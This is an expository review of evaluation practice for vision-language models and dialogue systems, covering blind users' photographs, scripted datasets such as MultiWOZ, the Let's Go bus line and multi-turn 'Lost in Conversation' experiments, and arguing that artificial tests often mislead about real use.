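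Garg, Morgan and colleagues instead compared good and bad photographs in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025). They selected 1,859 VizWiz pictures of household products, taken by blind people, and had four models describe each product. A description counted as correct only if it included the product, brand and variety, as far as people could identify them from the picture.

| Model | Clear photographs (%) | One flaw (%) | Several flaws (%) |
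|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5 | 82.8 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7 | 78.7 | 66.9 |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8 | 48.3 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1 | 55.7 | 36.1 |

The flaws were mostly blur, bad framing and rotation. Garg and colleagues left out pictures that most crowd workers couldn't describe, so sighted people could still recognise the products in the rest. GPT-4.1 got 74.9 per cent of all the flawed pictures right, about 24 points lower than on the clear ones. Molmo and Llama were practically tied on the clear photographs, where Molmo led by five pictures out of 729, but Llama led by 90 out of 1,130 on the flawed ones. The clear photographs would therefore have been very little help to someone choosing between the two for a blind person's phone.

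Flawed pictures are also too common to treat as exceptions. Garg and colleagues found an obvious flaw in 5,432 of the 8,031 VizWiz training photographs that contained text and that people could describe.

### Blind users and recent models

Unlike the experiment with product photographs, the study in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) included questions. The researchers gave 20 blind and low-vision people a phone app for two weeks in late 2024. The app used GPT-4o to describe a photograph in one sentence, and the user could then ask about it. Participants chose what to photograph and what to ask, although the researchers reminded them daily to use the app and told them not to base critical decisions on it alone.

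The descriptions contained nothing false 91.8 per cent of the time. This is a large improvement on an older captioning model that the same group had studied, which received the top accuracy score for only 32 per cent of its descriptions, under a somewhat different scoring scheme. The app did much worse at answering questions, giving incorrect answers 22.2 per cent of the time and declining to answer another 10.8 per cent. When people asked about text or graphics, 34.6 per cent of the replies contained something false, such as a wrong address, cooking time or dose of medicine.

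Both figures come from the same model and the same users, so a test of descriptions alone would have made the app look considerably more reliable than it was. The questions were probably also harder, since people tended to ask when they wanted a small detail or the exact words on a label, but that was when they needed help. Participants still rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and someone who cannot see the packet has no easy way to notice that 100 mg should have been 200 mg.

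Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind or low-vision users of AI tools, who described similar mistakes. One had been told that a can of pears contained peaches, to which her husband was severely allergic. Respondents reported missing information, such as the kind of beans in a can described only as "beans", more often than false information. Most said they usually needed two or three photographs to find out what they wanted. A score based on a single photograph may therefore understate how often people eventually succeed, and it leaves out the time they spend trying.

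These recent figures can't be compared with the 2018 scores, because the tasks and scoring are different. They suggest that naming a product in a clear photograph is close to solved, and that much of the remaining difficulty is in handling flawed photographs and reading text. Singh and colleagues noticed in 2019 that their text reader failed on rotated words. Sideways and upside-down text was still a problem in 2025, when *ROSA* interviewed visually impaired people and then built test sets around it. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so current error rates are probably lower.

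### Questions about text

Text-only questions can have the same fault. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. They could see the passage as they wrote, so they knew the answer and could borrow the passage's words. A person who wants to know something hasn't seen the answer or its wording, and can't be sure that the passage contains it. A model that mainly looks for matching words could therefore do better on SQuAD than on that person's questions.

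The students who wrote Spider's questions to cover query patterns also gave models help that a real user wouldn't. In one question, they ask which customers "bought product 'food' at least once". The wording helps a model find the right column, but a shop manager who had never seen the database wouldn't know it had a column called "product". De Vries and colleagues note that questions in other database collections rarely mention column names.

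Natural Questions avoids this problem because the people who typed its questions into Google had not seen the text containing the answers. The Advising dataset took some of its questions about university courses from a department's Facebook page, but computer science students who knew the database wrote the rest.

De Vries and colleagues argue, reasonably, that models trained on SQuAD or Spider may be much less useful to real users than their scores imply, but they give no figures for either dataset. Cao and colleagues measured gains of 19 and 5 points for pictures, and the difference for text could be much larger or smaller. Real queries also depend on the service people type them into. Someone may type a few words into a search engine, expecting a list of pages, but explain the whole problem to a chatbot.

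## Scripted role-play in booking dialogues: MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ is a collection of 10,438 typed conversations in which crowd workers play tourists in Cambridge and the clerks who help them. As in dialog bAbI, a program decides what the tourist wants, but here people write the requests. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) wanted many more labelled conversations than researchers had. MultiWOZ's training set has 8,438 conversations, while the largest training set they compared it with has 2,425.

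### How the conversations were made

The program works from a list of everything the database records about hotels, restaurants, trains and four other subjects. It picks the tourist's wishes at random, such as a four-star hotel in the centre with wifi, and sets whether the tourist must also book. Sometimes it picks a combination that doesn't exist and supplies an alternative. Fixed rules turn the result into sentences, which the worker playing the tourist sees a few at a time.

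The worker playing the clerk enters the tourist's wishes in a web form, gets back the matching entries and types a reply. The form's contents at each turn also serve as the label for what the tourist wants at that point, so nobody has to add that label separately. Other workers later labelled what each reply does, such as offering a booking. In all, 1,249 people contributed, and several could work on the same conversation, so the tourist might be a different person from one message to the next. *Where is the context?* (2020), a critique of dialogue datasets, describes the tourists as people who were "asked to want to achieve a certain goal".

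### A script and its dialogue

De Vries and colleagues reprint one script beside the conversation it produced. In the script, a tourist is looking for a cheap place to stay "in the type of hotel", with free parking and wifi, for six people for three nights from Tuesday. If the booking fails, the tourist should try two nights.

The worker first asked for a place that "has cheap price range it should be in a type of hotel". "Price range" and "type" are the database's names for these details. The program had put them into its sentences, and the worker copied them along with the clumsy grammar. Later the clerk reported that the booking had failed and suggested another day or a shorter stay. The worker replied "how about only 2 nights", almost word for word from the script, and the second booking succeeded.

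In that reply the worker copied a decision as well as a phrase. A traveller with three days of meetings might have tried another hotel or asked about Wednesday. De Vries and colleagues point out that a search in MultiWOZ never takes more than two attempts and the tourist always finishes one booking before starting the next, so nobody changes the restaurant after seeing the train times.

Copied wording can raise a system's score because the training and test conversations, which Budzianowski and colleagues split at random, are based on the same sentence patterns. A model that learns to look for the word before "price range" will often be right in the test, but this won't help it with someone who asks for "nothing fancy". *RADDLE* (2020), a benchmark for booking systems, includes wordier and terser requests because template instructions tend to produce a "perfect" user who is always precise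 and concise.

The fixed course of events hides other weaknesses. A system that forgets the hotel when the conversation turns to trains keeps its score if the tourist never mentions the hotel again. To make comparisons fair, Budzianowski and colleagues also limited the test set to conversations in which the tourist completed the whole task, but this removes some of the conversations in which a clerk and a tourist failed to sort out a problem.

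Even so, MultiWOZ was hard for the systems of 2018. Budzianowski and colleagues gave their best model the correct record of the tourist's wishes at every turn. It still offered a suitable place in only 71 per cent of conversations, and in 61 per cent it also supplied everything the tourist had asked for. The researchers could calculate these figures automatically because the script defines success, but they warned that testing without real users can mislead.

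### CROWDSS: instructions that avoid the obvious words

Frommherz and Zarcone (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Ecologically-Valid Dialogue Data for German*, kept most of the MultiWOZ method but changed the instructions. Their collection, CROWDSS, has 113 typed conversations with an imaginary in-car assistant that finds restaurants and sometimes books a table. Thirty-four people wrote the driver's messages and 23 others wrote the assistant's.

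Workers playing the drivers used ten handwritten situations. In one, the driver has spent several holidays in Brittany with his girlfriend and come to love baguettes, cheese and red wine. He wants to take her out tonight, somewhere neither too expensive nor the very cheapest, and bring their dachshund, Benno. The worker has to infer that he wants a table for two at a mid-priced French restaurant that admits dogs. The text doesn't include the German word for "dog" or a time for the booking. Workers could also choose what to do if a request failed and pick a district from a map of an invented town.

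To see whether this worked, Frommherz and Zarcone drew 113 restaurant conversations of similar length from MultiWOZ. They marked every detail that mattered to the booking, such as the cuisine or the number of guests, in the instructions and the user's messages. They then counted how many of the user's details came from the instructions, and how many used exactly the same words. They also measured the overlap in general vocabulary as the share of different content words in the instructions that the user repeated, after removing words like "the" and reducing the rest to their dictionary forms.

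| Measure | MultiWOZ sample | CROWDSS |
|---|---|---|
| User's details that were in the instructions (%) | 95 | 75 |
| User's details worded exactly as in the instructions (%) | 85 | 15 |
| Instructions' content words that the user repeated (%) | 51 | 15 |
| Conversations with details in the same order as the instructions | 46 of 113 | 5 of 113 |
| Changed requests whose old and new values were both in the instructions | 43 of 43 | 4 of 31 |

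The last row is the best evidence that the course of events in MultiWOZ was fixed. Whenever a MultiWOZ tourist replaced one wish with another, the replacement was already in the script, whereas CROWDSS users nearly always came up with their own.

The figures on wording are harder to interpret, partly because one collection is in English and the other in German. Frommherz and Zarcone argue that the two languages have similar vocabularies for such an everyday task, which is reasonable but untested. They compared only restaurant conversations, but a driver talking to a car may phrase things differently from a tourist writing to a clerk. They also told the drivers to imagine speaking and to take one step at a time, so the instructions differed as well as the situations.

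The low overlap is also partly a result of how the instructions were worded. Nobody can copy the word "French" from instructions that don't contain it, and a driver has no reason to mention croissants to a booking system. Conversely, some of the overlap in MultiWOZ is harmless, because a person who wants Chinese food will normally say "Chinese" however the instructions are worded. To separate priming from ordinary word choice, a researcher would need requests from diners who had no instructions.

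CROWDSS therefore contains more varied and probably more natural conversations, but this doesn't establish that it would better predict how a system performs in use. Frommherz and Zarcone neither trained nor tested a system on it. They found that the same situation could lead to quite different conversations, which makes the method easier to extend. But the ten situations provide only ten tasks, whereas MultiWOZ generated its tasks in large numbers. The freedom given to participants also makes automatic scoring harder, because a driver who picks his own district won't match any answer written in advance.

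### Testing MultiWOZ models on other wording

Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, measured how well models understand MultiWOZ requests that people phrase in their own way. They trained the models to convert a user's message into labels, for example that the user wants a train to Cambridge arriving by 13:45. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

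Liu and colleagues first used programs to alter the test messages. One program paraphrased them, and another had a synthetic voice read them aloud and a speech recogniser turn them back into text. For the final test, they took 120 sets of labels from MultiWOZ and asked people to express each set aloud in two different ways, "in their own language habits". The same recogniser transcribed the resulting 240 recordings. The table gives the results for BERT, a widely used language model of the time, and MILU, an older kind of neural network.

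| Test messages | BERT (F1) | MILU (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original MultiWOZ | 93.4 | 91.3 |
| Paraphrased by program | 88.5 | 87.2 |
| Read by a synthetic voice, then recognised | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| Phrased and spoken by people, then recognised | 65.2 | 63.6 |

Priming explains only part of the 28-point fall in BERT's score between the first and last rows. People recorded themselves on their own computers, with whatever noise was around them, and the recogniser once turned "please" into "police". Asking for two different wordings also pushes people away from the phrase they would use first. When Liu and colleagues checked BERT's 48 errors by hand, they attributed 21 at least partly to unfamiliar phrasing. BERT labelled nothing in the ordinary question "How much should I pay for the train ticket?"

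The five-point drop on paraphrases is not affected by the problems with speech, but it probably understates the effect of wording. The paraphrasing program was trained on MultiWOZ conversations, so its sentences may well have kept much of their style. As far as this experiment shows, the effect of natural wording on typed requests could lie anywhere between these two figures.

BERT stayed ahead of MILU on all four sets. The altered messages also predicted improvement fairly well. After Liu and colleagues added such messages to the training data, BERT's average score rose by 4.1 points on the altered tests and by 3.9 on people's own wording. MILU's rose by 4.4 and 3.2. A developer could have used the artificial tests to decide that the extra training was worthwhile, even though scores on them were about 20 points higher than on the recordings.

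The researchers in this experiment still gave participants their goals. Participants also expressed a few labels at a time instead of completing a trip, so the experiment did not test the effect of the fixed course of events. That effect may matter more today because current chatbots are trained on far more text than BERT was, including many ways to ask for a train fare, but can still make mistakes when a customer reopens an earlier booking.

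### Conversations by professional writers: UPHELD

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tried to avoid unnatural dialogue in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* by hiring professional writers through their employer, the freelance marketplace Upwork. The writers composed whole conversations between a user and an assistant, on subjects such as a printer that won't print and a student choosing a degree. They received a general situation and a style instead of a list of details to mention, and were told to avoid a rigid, linear exchange. Other professionals reviewed the conversations.

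The UPHELD collection has 800 fully labelled conversations of about 11 turns each. Nine language models received each conversation up to some point and wrote the next reply. Five people compared each reply with the original writer's. They rated how closely the two matched in content and in style, and separately whether the model's reply was a reasonable way to continue. They gave 153,578 ratings in total.

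Subasic and colleagues used these ratings to check the automatic measures that developers often use in place of people. The best single measure for content converts both replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how similar the lists are. Its scores correlated at 0.58 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Measures that count shared words reached 0.34 at best. Language models used as judges ranged from 0.23 to 0.40 depending on their instructions, and did no better on style.

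These results give good reason to check a model judge against people, but they are weaker evidence that such judges are generally poor. For the lowest figure, the judge was asked whether a reply seemed natural and human, while the people rated whether two replies had the same content. All five people gave the same rating only about a quarter of the time. In a separate breakdown, one judge's correlation with the content ratings was 0.33 overall but 0.83 where all five people agreed. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) reports that a model judge agreed with human raters that human-written replies in training simulations for professionals were better than those of language models.

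Subasic and colleagues got closer to the human ratings by combining the automatic measures. One combination reached 0.63 on content in UPHELD but only 0.23 on conversations from a chatbot-comparison site. Another reached 0.55 on UPHELD and 0.49 on the other conversations. Anyone who wanted a measure to use elsewhere would therefore have been wrong to choose the one with the best score on UPHELD.

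"Realistic" in the paper's title mostly means that the conversations have a believable subject, tone and length. Professionals judged this resemblance, and it is a real improvement on a tourist who wants something "in the type of hotel". The evidence on length is weaker than it looks, because Subasic and colleagues base normal length on other research collections, many of them also made by paid participants. The problems in UPHELD conversations, such as a broken printer, are also invented. A writer who composes both sides knows what the user means and how the problem will be solved, so real misunderstandings appear only if the writer thinks of them.

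The scoring is also a problem because a good reply can differ from the writer's. In one example about buying a vehicle, the writer's assistant mentions a popular Ford truck and asks whether the buyer has test-driven one, while the model asks six questions about budget, passengers and other needs. A rater gave the model the lowest mark for content. Many buyers would find six questions at once tiresome, but some would prefer them to a sales pitch. Subasic and colleagues reply that practical tasks leave less room for different answers than matters of opinion do. They had GPT-4o answer the same prompts twice, and its two answers had similar content 93 per cent of the time for UPHELD and 74 per cent for open-ended questions. Those figures measure GPT-4o's consistency, not how many different answers a user would accept.

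Subasic and colleagues also trained a version of the open model Llama 3.1 on other UPHELD conversations. It scored about 40 per cent higher for content and style than the untrained models, roughly matching GPT-5, but its replies were rated about as reasonable as the other models'. The training had made the model write more like the people who wrote the test. Only testing it with users who have a broken printer could show whether they would get more help from it.

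## Recruited callers and real passengers: the Let's Go bus line

Let's Go was a telephone service that gave bus times to the public in Pittsburgh, and its makers also used it for research. Its callers needed the information for real trips, whereas the printer problems in UPHELD were invented. Researchers could therefore test the same system, and later several competing ones, with both recruited callers and real passengers.

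A group at Carnegie Mellon University first built Let's Go to study how elderly people and non-native speakers talk to machines. Managers at the Port Authority, which runs the local buses, tried it in 2004 and thought it could answer the phone after their staff went home. In March 2005 it began taking calls at night, replacing a recording that told callers to ring back in business hours. *Beyond Turing* (2019) reports more than 170,000 conversations over 11 years.

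The research version had let callers phrase their requests fairly freely. Before opening the line to the public, the group changed the system to ask for one thing at a time (departure stop, destination, travel time) and confirm each answer. Even so, the speech recogniser made 68 errors per hundred words in the first three weeks, as Raux, Langner and colleagues (2005) report in *Let's Go Public!*. In more controlled conditions, the same recogniser had made 17 with native speakers and 43 with non-native speakers. People called from the street and from rooms with loud televisions and crying babies, and some talked to other people during the call.

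### One system, two groups of callers

In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (2007), Ai, Raux and colleagues first reviewed how 15 earlier studies had found their participants. Most used students or colleagues, and only one had recruited likely users through a market research company. Following the usual practice, the researchers brought 39 native English speakers from the University of Pittsburgh into a lab to call Let's Go on a landline. Each participant had to ask about three trips, shown as maps and pictures so that the instructions wouldn't suggest what to say. The researchers compared 102 of these calls with 200 that the public made to the same version of the system over four days.

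The recruited callers completed 80.7 per cent of their calls, compared with 67 per cent for the public. A call counted as complete if the system got enough information to search for a bus and told the caller the result, or said that it didn't cover the route. The difference of almost 14 percentage points has a standard error of about 5, assuming the calls are independent. The difference might have been larger with other tasks, because one of the three trips required a change of bus, which Let's Go wasn't designed to handle.

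The recruited callers also took more turns, used more words per turn and spoke faster. The public interrupted more, pressed the phone's keys more and asked for help more often. Twenty per cent of the public's first replies contained only background noise, compared with 2 per cent in the lab. Most passengers answered "What can I do for you?" with a route number, while recruited callers often started with a place. Many passengers already knew which bus they wanted and only needed the time, but the lab tasks were written for someone finding a way across town.

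Ai and colleagues concluded that the two sets of conversations had a similar structure, and that either might be good enough for training a user simulator that only chooses what kind of thing to say next. This is hard to reconcile with their own counts. They sorted the turns into seven kinds of action, such as giving information or answering yes or no, and four differed significantly between the two sets.

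The people, their motives, the phones, the surroundings and the tasks all differed, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. Real use also varies. *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests* (Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen, 2006) compared usability tests of another bus timetable line with 30 months of real calls. The tests differed significantly from real use, but the first real calls also differed significantly from later ones.

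### The Spoken Dialog Challenge

Ai and colleagues tested only one system, so they could measure a gap in scores but not a change in ranking. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) compared four systems for the same job, including the existing Let's Go. Most callers in the controlled test were speech researchers from the participating groups. The callers phoned each system twice to ask about trips shown mainly in pictures, and most didn't know Pittsburgh. One system, which a graduate student had built as a class project, had connection problems and completed only about 38 per cent of its calls, so the organisers left it out of the public test. The other three answered the public line in two-day turns in July and August 2010, for a total of 14 days each.

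| System | Controlled calls | Completed (%) | Public calls | Completed (%) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 91 | 64.9 | 633 | 60.3 | 4.6 |
| SYS3 | 75 | 89.4 | 430 | 64.6 | 24.8 |
| SYS4 | 83 | 74.6 | 670 | 71.9 | 2.7 |

SYS3 led SYS4 by 15 points with the researchers and trailed it by 7 with the public. Each difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. If the Port Authority had picked the winner of the controlled test, about seven fewer callers in every hundred would have got what they asked for.

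SYS1 came last both times, so the rank correlation is 0.5, which means little with only three systems. So few calls were controlled that the score gaps for SYS1 and SYS4 could easily be chance, whereas SYS3's gap is nearly six times its standard error.

Black and colleagues also recorded what each system told its callers. Their figures can be converted into shares of all calls:

| Outcome (% of calls) | SYS1 controlled | SYS1 public | SYS3 controlled | SYS3 public | SYS4 controlled | SYS4 public |
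|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 65 | 60 | 89 | 65 | 75 | 72 |
| Wrong bus information | 26 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Wrongly told there was no bus or no coverage | 6 | 14 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| No information | 3 | 19 | 1 | 14 | 10 | 11 |

SYS1's score gap is small because two large changes nearly cancel out. It gave wrong bus information far less often to the public than to the researchers, but many more public calls ended with no information. SYS3 never wrongly told a researcher that there was no bus, yet it did this to 18 per cent of public callers. A developer who used the controlled calls to decide what to fix would have worked on wrong bus times, the least common failure in public use for all three systems.

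Some of this may come from the callers. A researcher who had never been to Pittsburgh might not notice that the system had confirmed the wrong stop, and a passenger might hang up because the bus had arrived. Black and colleagues counted such calls as failures because they usually couldn't tell why the caller had hung up.

### Recognition errors and completed calls

Black and colleagues' explanation mostly concerns speech recognition. All three systems made more recognition errors with the public than with the researchers. Errors per hundred words rose from 38.4 to 43.8 for SYS1, from 27.9 to 42.5 for SYS3 and from 27.5 to 35.7 for SYS4.

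For each system they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of success as 1/(1 + e^−(a + bw)), where w is the call's word error rate and a and b are fitted to the data. A negative b means that success becomes less likely as errors increase. The relation was very similar across the systems, although their designs were quite different. *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* (Raux, Bohus and colleagues, 2006) had reported a similar relation in the first month of public calls. When calls were grouped by error rate, the success rate fell in almost a straight line (R² = 0.97 above 10 per cent errors), though a fit to group averages is a much weaker guide to any single call.

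SYS4 was stricter than SYS3 about asking for one piece of information at a time. Black and colleagues suggest that this helped it recognise what passengers said, while the researchers' way of speaking may have depended less on the system's prompts. If so, this advantage of SYS4's design didn't show in the controlled test because the callers already knew how to talk to such a system. But recognition can't explain the whole reversal, because SYS3 and SYS4 had practically the same error rate with the researchers and SYS3's completion rate was still 15 percentage points higher.

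The challenge also tested a technique that had made systems more robust to recognition errors in laboratory studies. Speech recognisers produce a ranked list of guesses, and a conventional system acts on the top one. AT&T's entry, whose call counts match those of SYS4, instead kept a probability for every possible answer and updated it as the caller repeated or corrected things. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use* (Williams, 2011) compared the two approaches on 4,085 answers from the public. The technique raised accuracy by 2.0 points for bus routes and 8.7 for dates, but lowered it by 3.6 for places and 10.8 for times. Places were by far the most common, so overall accuracy fell slightly.

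Williams traced part of the harm to programming errors, which could have happened anywhere, but the problem with places had more to do with real use. The system assumed that people would ask for a place in proportion to its number of bus stops, so it gave the airport, with one stop, a very low starting probability, even though the airport was very popular. Invented trips can't reveal a mistake like this unless whoever writes them already knows where people want to go.

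### Success when nobody knows the caller's goal

Passengers, unlike recruited callers, have no task card to check the system's answers against, so two of the researchers listened to recordings of the first public calls to Let's Go and judged whether the system had understood and answered each caller's need. They allowed some tolerance, such as when the system misheard a stop as a nearby one and the caller accepted it. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By the main judge's labels, 43.3 per cent of the calls succeeded.

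Even careful listeners can misjudge calls from real passengers. Some callers gave up on a difficult conversation and immediately rang again, so one request could count as a failure and then a success. Listeners also can't tell when a passenger names the wrong stop, so a correct answer for that stop looks like a success. If a recruited caller misreads the map and makes the same mistake, a scorer can catch it by checking the card.

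The automatic rule that Ai and colleagues used can count a call as "complete" even when the bus information is wrong. When Raux and colleagues checked a sample of complete public calls by hand, 79 per cent were successful. If that rate also held for the 2007 calls, only about 53 per cent of the public's calls gave a right answer, compared with the 67 per cent counted as complete. We don't know whether the same correction applies to recruited callers, so correcting both groups could widen or narrow the gap between them.

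People judged every call in the challenge by hand, but they still had to decide which answers to accept. They allowed a stop within 15 minutes' walk, a time within an hour of the one requested, and another bus that served the same route. Many passengers would be unhappy with a bus an hour later. And if someone asks for a direct bus to the airport and there is none from that stop, "No" is correct but much less useful than directions to a stop two blocks away. Black and colleagues wondered whether success should be a matter of degree, but did not settle how to measure it.

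*Learning from Real Users* (2015) describes callers' feedback as inconsistent and proposes neural networks that judge success from the course of the conversation, without knowing the caller's goal. A dialogue system trained on the best network's judgements did at least as well as one trained with knowledge of the task. But the networks had been trained on simulated users, whose goals were known.

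### Ratings by participants and observers

Passengers calling for a bus time mostly don't want to answer a questionnaire, so researchers who study caller satisfaction often ask other people to rate the recordings. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, recommend this as the general practice. They used 128 calls to Let's Go from a lab study in which 38 callers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 during each call. Students with some knowledge of dialogue systems later rated the same calls. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66, but some agreement was guaranteed because both started every call at 5.

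Agreement was lower in *Predicting Ratings of Real Dialogue Participants* (Georgila, Gordon and colleagues, 2020). Its participants, whom the paper calls real users, were 18 people carrying out set tasks, such as turning off a television, with a hidden person playing a home assistant. They rated each typed conversation from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, and crowd workers then read and rated the same conversations. The correlations between the participants' and crowd workers' ratings ranged from 0.20 for naturalness to 0.43 for overall quality.

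Georgila and colleagues also had crowd workers rate 72 artificial conversations between a program and a user simulator. They then fitted formulas to predict ratings from three yes-or-no features: whether the assistant was chatty (C), whether it said exactly what it had done (E), and whether it misunderstood a request (M). For overall quality, the formulas were:

| Conversations and raters used to fit the formula | Predicted rating | Typical error on participants' ratings |
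|---|---|---|
| Human participants, rated by themselves | 5.8 + 0.4C + 0.3E − 2.0M | 1.43 |
| Human participants, rated by observers | 4.8 + 0.5C + 0.2E − 0.9M | 1.64 |
| Artificial conversations, rated by observers | 5.8 + 0.3C − 2.0M | 1.45 |

The error is the root mean square error on 48 held-out conversations. A misunderstanding lowered the assistant's score by 2.0 points among the people who experienced it, but by only 0.9 among those who read about it afterwards. Observers of the artificial conversations happened to penalise misunderstandings as heavily as the participants did, which is why that formula came so close.

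Georgila and colleagues conclude that artificial conversations could be enough to predict overall quality, intelligence and naturalness. The formula based on artificial conversations predicted participants' ratings of intelligence and naturalness significantly better than the formula based on observers' ratings of the human conversations. For overall quality, none of the differences between formulas was significant, but a test on 48 conversations could easily miss a real difference. For friendliness, the artificial formula was clearly worse than the one based on participants' own ratings, with an error of 1.45 against 1.10.

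The setting also made prediction easier than it would be on a bus line. The experimenters decided in advance whether the assistant would misunderstand, so one yes-or-no feature captured most of what went wrong. Raux and colleagues examined 102 public calls to Let's Go and found an average of 3.8 turn-taking failures per call, such as the system mistaking a noise for an interruption and stopping mid-speech.

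Observers' average ratings can match participants' even when the two groups disagree about individual conversations. *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, found that participants and observers who had not taken part gave almost identical average usability ratings, after adjustment for factors such as translation quality. This supports using observers to estimate a system's average rating, but not to find the conversations that annoyed users. Asking observers for more detail may not help much. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found that when observers rated separate qualities from transcripts, many of the ratings reflected one general impression of whether the conversation was good.

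## One message or several turns: the Lost in Conversation experiments

Let's Go asked its callers for one thing at a time, so they gave the details of every trip over several turns. People also talk this way without being asked, as in the database study, where 36 per cent of the questions depended on their context. In the 1983 simulation of a sales assistant that de Vries and colleagues cite, customers corrected themselves with remarks like "I should have said", and even people told to write self-contained requests tended to write fragments.

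A single-turn test measures none of this, and turn-by-turn scoring on recorded conversations doesn't measure recovery from mistakes. If an assistant books Tuesday for a traveller who asked for Thursday, the recorded traveller doesn't object, because the human clerk got the day right. The test can't show whether the assistant would correct the booking, insist on Tuesday or book a second room.

De Vries and colleagues concluded that only a test with a person in the conversation can measure recovery. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper substitute for the person, a program that plays the user. The model has to continue from its own earlier replies, good or bad. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, named it an outstanding paper.

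### Splitting a task into pieces

Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from single-turn benchmarks and split each into pieces they call shards. One instruction is a school maths problem about Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready. In later messages, the user mentions his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will give three hours, and must then abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

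The experiment compares three conditions. In FULL, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In SHARDED, it gets the instruction in pieces over several messages. In CONCAT, it gets all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.

CONCAT is the key control because splitting an instruction also rewords it. If a model does well in FULL and badly in SHARDED, the cause may be confusing wording or a detail lost in the rewording. The CONCAT list uses the same new wording, so if a model does well there but badly in SHARDED, the problem is the way the information arrives. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same distinction to models that look up documents before they answer. It reports that some systems got worse as soon as the question became a set of conversational clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns.

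GPT-4o-mini plays the user in SHARDED. It has all the pieces, picks the one that best fits the model's last reply, rephrases it lightly and reveals no more than one per message. Whenever the model proposes a solution, a program scores it. The conversation ends when the model gets the answer right or the user has nothing left to reveal. Laban and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version that the model's best attempt counts, which gives the model an advantage it lacks in the other two conditions, where it gets only one attempt. They checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors that disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2 per cent.

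### Fifteen models on six tasks

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per condition with 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model did worse in SHARDED than in FULL on every task. These are the average scores, over 13 models for the summaries and all 15 for the rest:

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
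| Write a database query (from Spider) | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Issue commands to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Solve a school maths problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Write a caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarise about twenty documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

New wording accounts for about 6 of the 21 points that models lost on Python functions, and for almost none of the loss on maths or software commands. Small models were more sensitive to the new wording than large ones.

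The paper gives several figures for the overall drop. The best supported is a relative loss of 39 per cent. Laban and colleagues divided the SHARDED score by the FULL score for each model and task, and the ratios averaged 61 per cent. A fall from 22 to 14 on summaries therefore counts as much as a fall from 88 to 56 on database queries would. The 2025 version also printed 35 per cent beside its opening diagram, and the conference version changed this figure to 39. The older number may have come from the four tasks with right and wrong answers, where the average score fell by 35 percentage points, from 84 to 49. The introduction to both versions also gives a fall from 90 to 65 per cent. This is a drop of 25 points, or 28 per cent in relative terms, and it matches no obvious average of the detailed results.

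The ranking of the models sometimes changed as well. On software commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 in FULL and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0, but in SHARDED, Llama scored 71.0 and Gemini 36.3. A developer who used the FULL scores to choose an assistant for people who explain themselves gradually would have chosen badly, although neither test measures real use.

Because revealing one small fact per message is an extreme way to talk, Laban and colleagues split 31 of the instructions into two to eight pieces each. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two pieces, and further splitting made little difference.

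Spreading a task over several turns did not by itself cause the problem. When Laban and colleagues gave the same two models a document to translate two sentences at a time, the models did about as well as when they got the whole document at once. A new sentence doesn't change the correct translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting changes the answer to the question about Jay. This also explains why models can do well on multi-turn benchmarks made up of separate, self-contained requests.

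### Aptitude and unreliability

Because Laban and colleagues repeated every conversation, they could distinguish a model that never solves a task from one that solves it only sometimes. If a model's scores on one instruction are S₁ to S_N, each from 0 to 100, they define:

- average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N)/N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

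Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction averaged about 50 points in SHARDED. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly lose reliability rather than ability.

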